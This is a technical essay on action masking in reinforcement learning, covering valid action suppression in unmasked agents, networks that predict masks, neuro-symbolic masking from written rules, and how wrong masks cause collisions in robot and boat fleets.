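Agents trained without a mask learn to avoid forbidden actions, but they can also learn to avoid those actions in states where they are needed, such as "descend" at the stairs that end a corridor. Zabounidis and colleagues call this valid action suppression. They derive their bound on the action's probability, e^(−K)/n, from a model that scores action a in state s as φ(s) · w_a, where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state and w_a is a list of weights for the action.

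The bound follows in four steps:

1. Whenever the agent tries to descend in the corridor, it does worse than average. Training therefore shifts the weights of "descend" so that its score falls in states like the corridor.
2. The stairs share features with the corridor, so the score of "descend" falls there too, although the agent has never seen them. In one update it falls by κ = η φ(s*) · E[π(a | s) |A(s, a)| φ(s)], where s* is the state at the stairs, η is the step size, E is the average over visited states and |A| is how much worse than average the action is.
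3. K is the sum of these falls. The changes in all n scores add up to zero, so the other scores rise on balance. If all scores start at zero, the sum of their exponentials can then never drop below its initial value of n.
4. The probability of "descend" at the stairs is e^(−K) divided by that sum, so it is at most e^(−K)/n.

The proof requires invalid actions to always be worse than the best valid one, and the features of the stairs to overlap with those of the visited states (κ > 0). With 43 actions, the probability of "descend" starts at 2.3%, and a K of 5.4 lowers it to about 0.01%.

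The paper describes the suppression as exponential in training steps, but the bound is exponential in K, which can grow slowly. Each fall is proportional to the action's current probability, so the falls shrink as the action becomes rare. If the corridor and the stairs had identical features and |A| stayed constant, K would grow only logarithmically with the number of updates.

An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, guarantees that the probability is at least exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest reward and β is the weight of the bonus. At common settings, this lower bound is too small to be useful. With r_max = 1, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is e^(−10,000).

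The experiments used Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, and a MiniHack task in which the agent crosses rooms and opens doors. In Craftax, the agent can descend only from a ladder, and only after killing eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of descending, when it was possible, fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within the first 50 million of a billion training steps. It stayed below 1% for more than 100 million steps. In MiniHack, the probability of opening a door, when one was available, fell from 9% to below 0.1%. With a mask, both probabilities stayed between about 50% and 100%.

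Most unmasked agents eventually recovered, so suppression in these tests mainly delayed learning. With the largest network, unmasked agents finished Craftax training with an average return of 43.9, compared with 45.6 for masked agents. On a smaller version of the game, they did slightly better than masked agents, at 19.2 against 18.9.

### Predicting which actions are valid

The masked agents in these experiments depended heavily on their masks. Without the masks, the agents' return in Craftax fell to −0.9 with all three kinds of network. Each achievement in the game is worth at least one point, so these agents achieved nothing and lost health. In MiniHack, the return fell from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3.

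Zabounidis and colleagues trace this to the network's internal features. In agents trained with a mask, the features were nearly the same whether or not an action was valid, with a correlation of about 0.8 or more. The mask already removed invalid actions, so training never rewarded the network for telling the two cases apart.

Their remedy is to make the network predict the mask. Each action gets an extra output, which estimates the probability that the action is valid in the current state. During training, the agent acts under the true mask, and the program also uses that mask as the correct answer for the predictions. The network minimises

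L = L_PPO + λ · L_prediction,

with λ = 10 in the main tests. In use, the agent masks every action whose predicted probability of being valid is 0.5 or less.

Most actions are invalid most of the time, and many mistakes in predicting the mask don't matter because the policy wouldn't choose the action. The prediction loss therefore weights each action by how much a mistake about it would change the policy. With the largest network, this weighting raised the return under predicted masks from 21.2 to 43.2. The correlation between features fell to about 0.4.

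The table gives average returns in Craftax over four training runs.

| Network | Never masked | Masked throughout | With predictor, true mask | With predictor, predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Transformer hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The paper reports a 2% loss from running without a supplied mask, based on comparing 43.2 with the 43.9 of agents that never had one. Compared with the same agents under the true mask, the loss is 11%. Agents trained without a mask also don't need one in use, and with two of the three networks they did slightly better than the predictor. The predictor has the advantages of avoiding the long period of suppression and making predictions that engineers can inspect.

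A predicted mask is a weak safeguard against collisions. The predictions were about 99% accurate, but rare mistakes accumulate over many steps. If a mask wrongly permits an action that causes a collision in 1% of steps, and the policy takes that action in half of those steps, a robot has a 63% chance of colliding within 200 steps.

### Supplying the rules and learning the facts

Neuro-symbolic action masking, the method of Han and colleagues, starts from written rules. The designer states when each action is allowed, and the network learns to recognise whether those conditions hold. One of their tasks is a Sudoku puzzle whose digits appear as handwritten images. The rule for writing a 3 in a cell is that its row and column don't already contain a 3. The agent has to learn which images show a 3:

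1. A network reads the image and assigns probabilities to possible descriptions of the board.
2. A logical circuit gives a probability of zero to impossible descriptions, such as one with two digits in the same cell.
3. The program takes the most probable description and checks each action's rule against it.
4. The mask removes the actions that fail, and the policy chooses from the rest.

The network needs no labels for the digits, because it learns from whether each move broke a rule. Since the rules connect many actions, one mistake can teach it about several. In one test, agents were trained on a single forbidden move. This method lowered the probability of four related moves, while an agent with an adjustable penalty learned to avoid only the forbidden one.

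The experiments covered 16 puzzles: Sudoku with and without images, placing queens on a chessboard, and colouring graphs. With the proposed method, between 0.1% and 6.1% of training runs broke a rule. With an earlier method that learns soft masks, the range was 5.9% to 98.2%. Most violations came early, before the network could read the board.

The predictor of Zabounidis and colleagues needs the correct mask for every training state, but it does not need the rules after training. Neuro-symbolic masking needs the rules during and after training, but it can learn from a signal that a rule was broken instead of correct masks. In a fleet, the rule might be that no boat may enter an occupied cell, and the network would learn from camera images which cells are occupied. Learning this would require some collisions or a simulator, and the network could still misclassify a cell later.

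### When the supplied mask is wrong

A mask computed from a map and messages can also be wrong. If it permits an unsafe action, the agent can collide, and an agent that has always relied on the mask may not have learned to avoid collisions on its own. If it forbids a safe action, the agent is delayed or can't use a route.

| Source of error | Mask takes the data at face value | Mask allows for the worst case |
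|---|---|---|
| Outdated map | Collision with a new obstacle, or a detour around one that has gone | Detours around places that might be blocked |
| Position error | Collision | Wider margins, which may close passages |
| Delayed messages | Collision | Earlier braking and more waiting |
| Vehicle outside the scheme | Collision | Giving way to moves that the vehicle never makes |

**Outdated maps.** If the water level in a lake falls and a sandbank surfaces where the map shows open water, the mask still permits the boat to move there, and the boat runs aground. A boat trained with penalties might also run aground, because the networks in the boat experiments receive the map as an input. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* proves that a shield against collisions stays safe if its model includes every transition that can really happen, even if it also includes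 impossible ones. A map that marks shallow water as "possibly land" meets this condition, though it causes some detours. If the shield must also keep a goal reachable, the model has to contain exactly the real transitions, because a route that relies on impossible ones won't reach the goal.

If each boat's position can be wrong by up to 5 metres, two boats may be up to 10 metres closer than they appear. To keep them 300 metres apart, the mask has to enforce a separation of 310 metres. The extra 10 metres hardly matter on a lake, but for the robot in the 90 cm passage, a few extra centimetres of margin could make the mask block the short route.

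*Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often vehicles collide under realistic conditions. Three cars following the same learned policies collided 0.37 times per 100 metres in a simple simulation, 2.10 times in a detailed simulation with imperfect sensors and actuators, and 4.49 times as physical models at 1:18 scale. The results varied widely between runs, and the detailed simulation also added a controller between the policy and the wheels, so position error explains only part of the increase. The policies were trained with collision penalties and had no mask, but a mask that used the same position data would be subject to the same errors.

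Engineers sometimes design a filter for errors smaller than the largest they observe. In tests by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, a real drone's motion differed from the filter's model by as much as 0.127. They designed the filter for differences of up to 0.052 because the larger ones were outliers. This made it less cautious than a filter built for the largest error, but it has no guarantee when an outlier occurs.

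In SafeConsensus, if an earlier boat's claim is delayed, a boat that hasn't received it may choose the same place. Waiting for the message takes time, and if the message is lost, the boat could wait indefinitely.

Old information also makes gaps look larger than they are. If the two robots in the corridor are approaching each other at 2 metres per second and A's information about B is half a second old, B may be 1 metre closer than it appears. At an apparent gap of 6.5 metres, the mask lets one robot carry on. But if the true gap is 5.5 metres, both have to brake, and letting one carry on makes a collision unavoidable. Subtracting 1 metre from every reported gap prevents this, but makes the robots brake too early if B has already slowed down.

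*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents a shield that allows for delayed observations. The shield considers every state the system could now be in, given the last state it received and the actions taken since. In a driving simulator, a longer delay made the shield brake earlier and intervene for longer. The car avoided collisions in all the scenarios tested.

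*Robust MADER* (Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues, 2023) adds a check for delayed messages to each vehicle's path planner. The planner produced collision-free paths in 100% of tests, compared with 83% for the next best method of the same type. It does not use a learned policy, but late messages cause the same problem in a fleet that exchanges claims.

A vehicle outside the scheme, such as a fishing boat, doesn't announce its next position, so SafeConsensus would ignore it. Masks based on right of way also fail, because they let one vehicle go first, which is safe only if the other waits. To be safe, the mask has to treat the outsider as part of the environment and allow only actions that are safe whatever the outsider does.

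The shield of Cano Córdoba and colleagues does this at a junction where a second car may brake or accelerate at any time. It prevented collisions there but repeatedly switched on and off during a single approach, because the worst case it guarded against often didn't happen.
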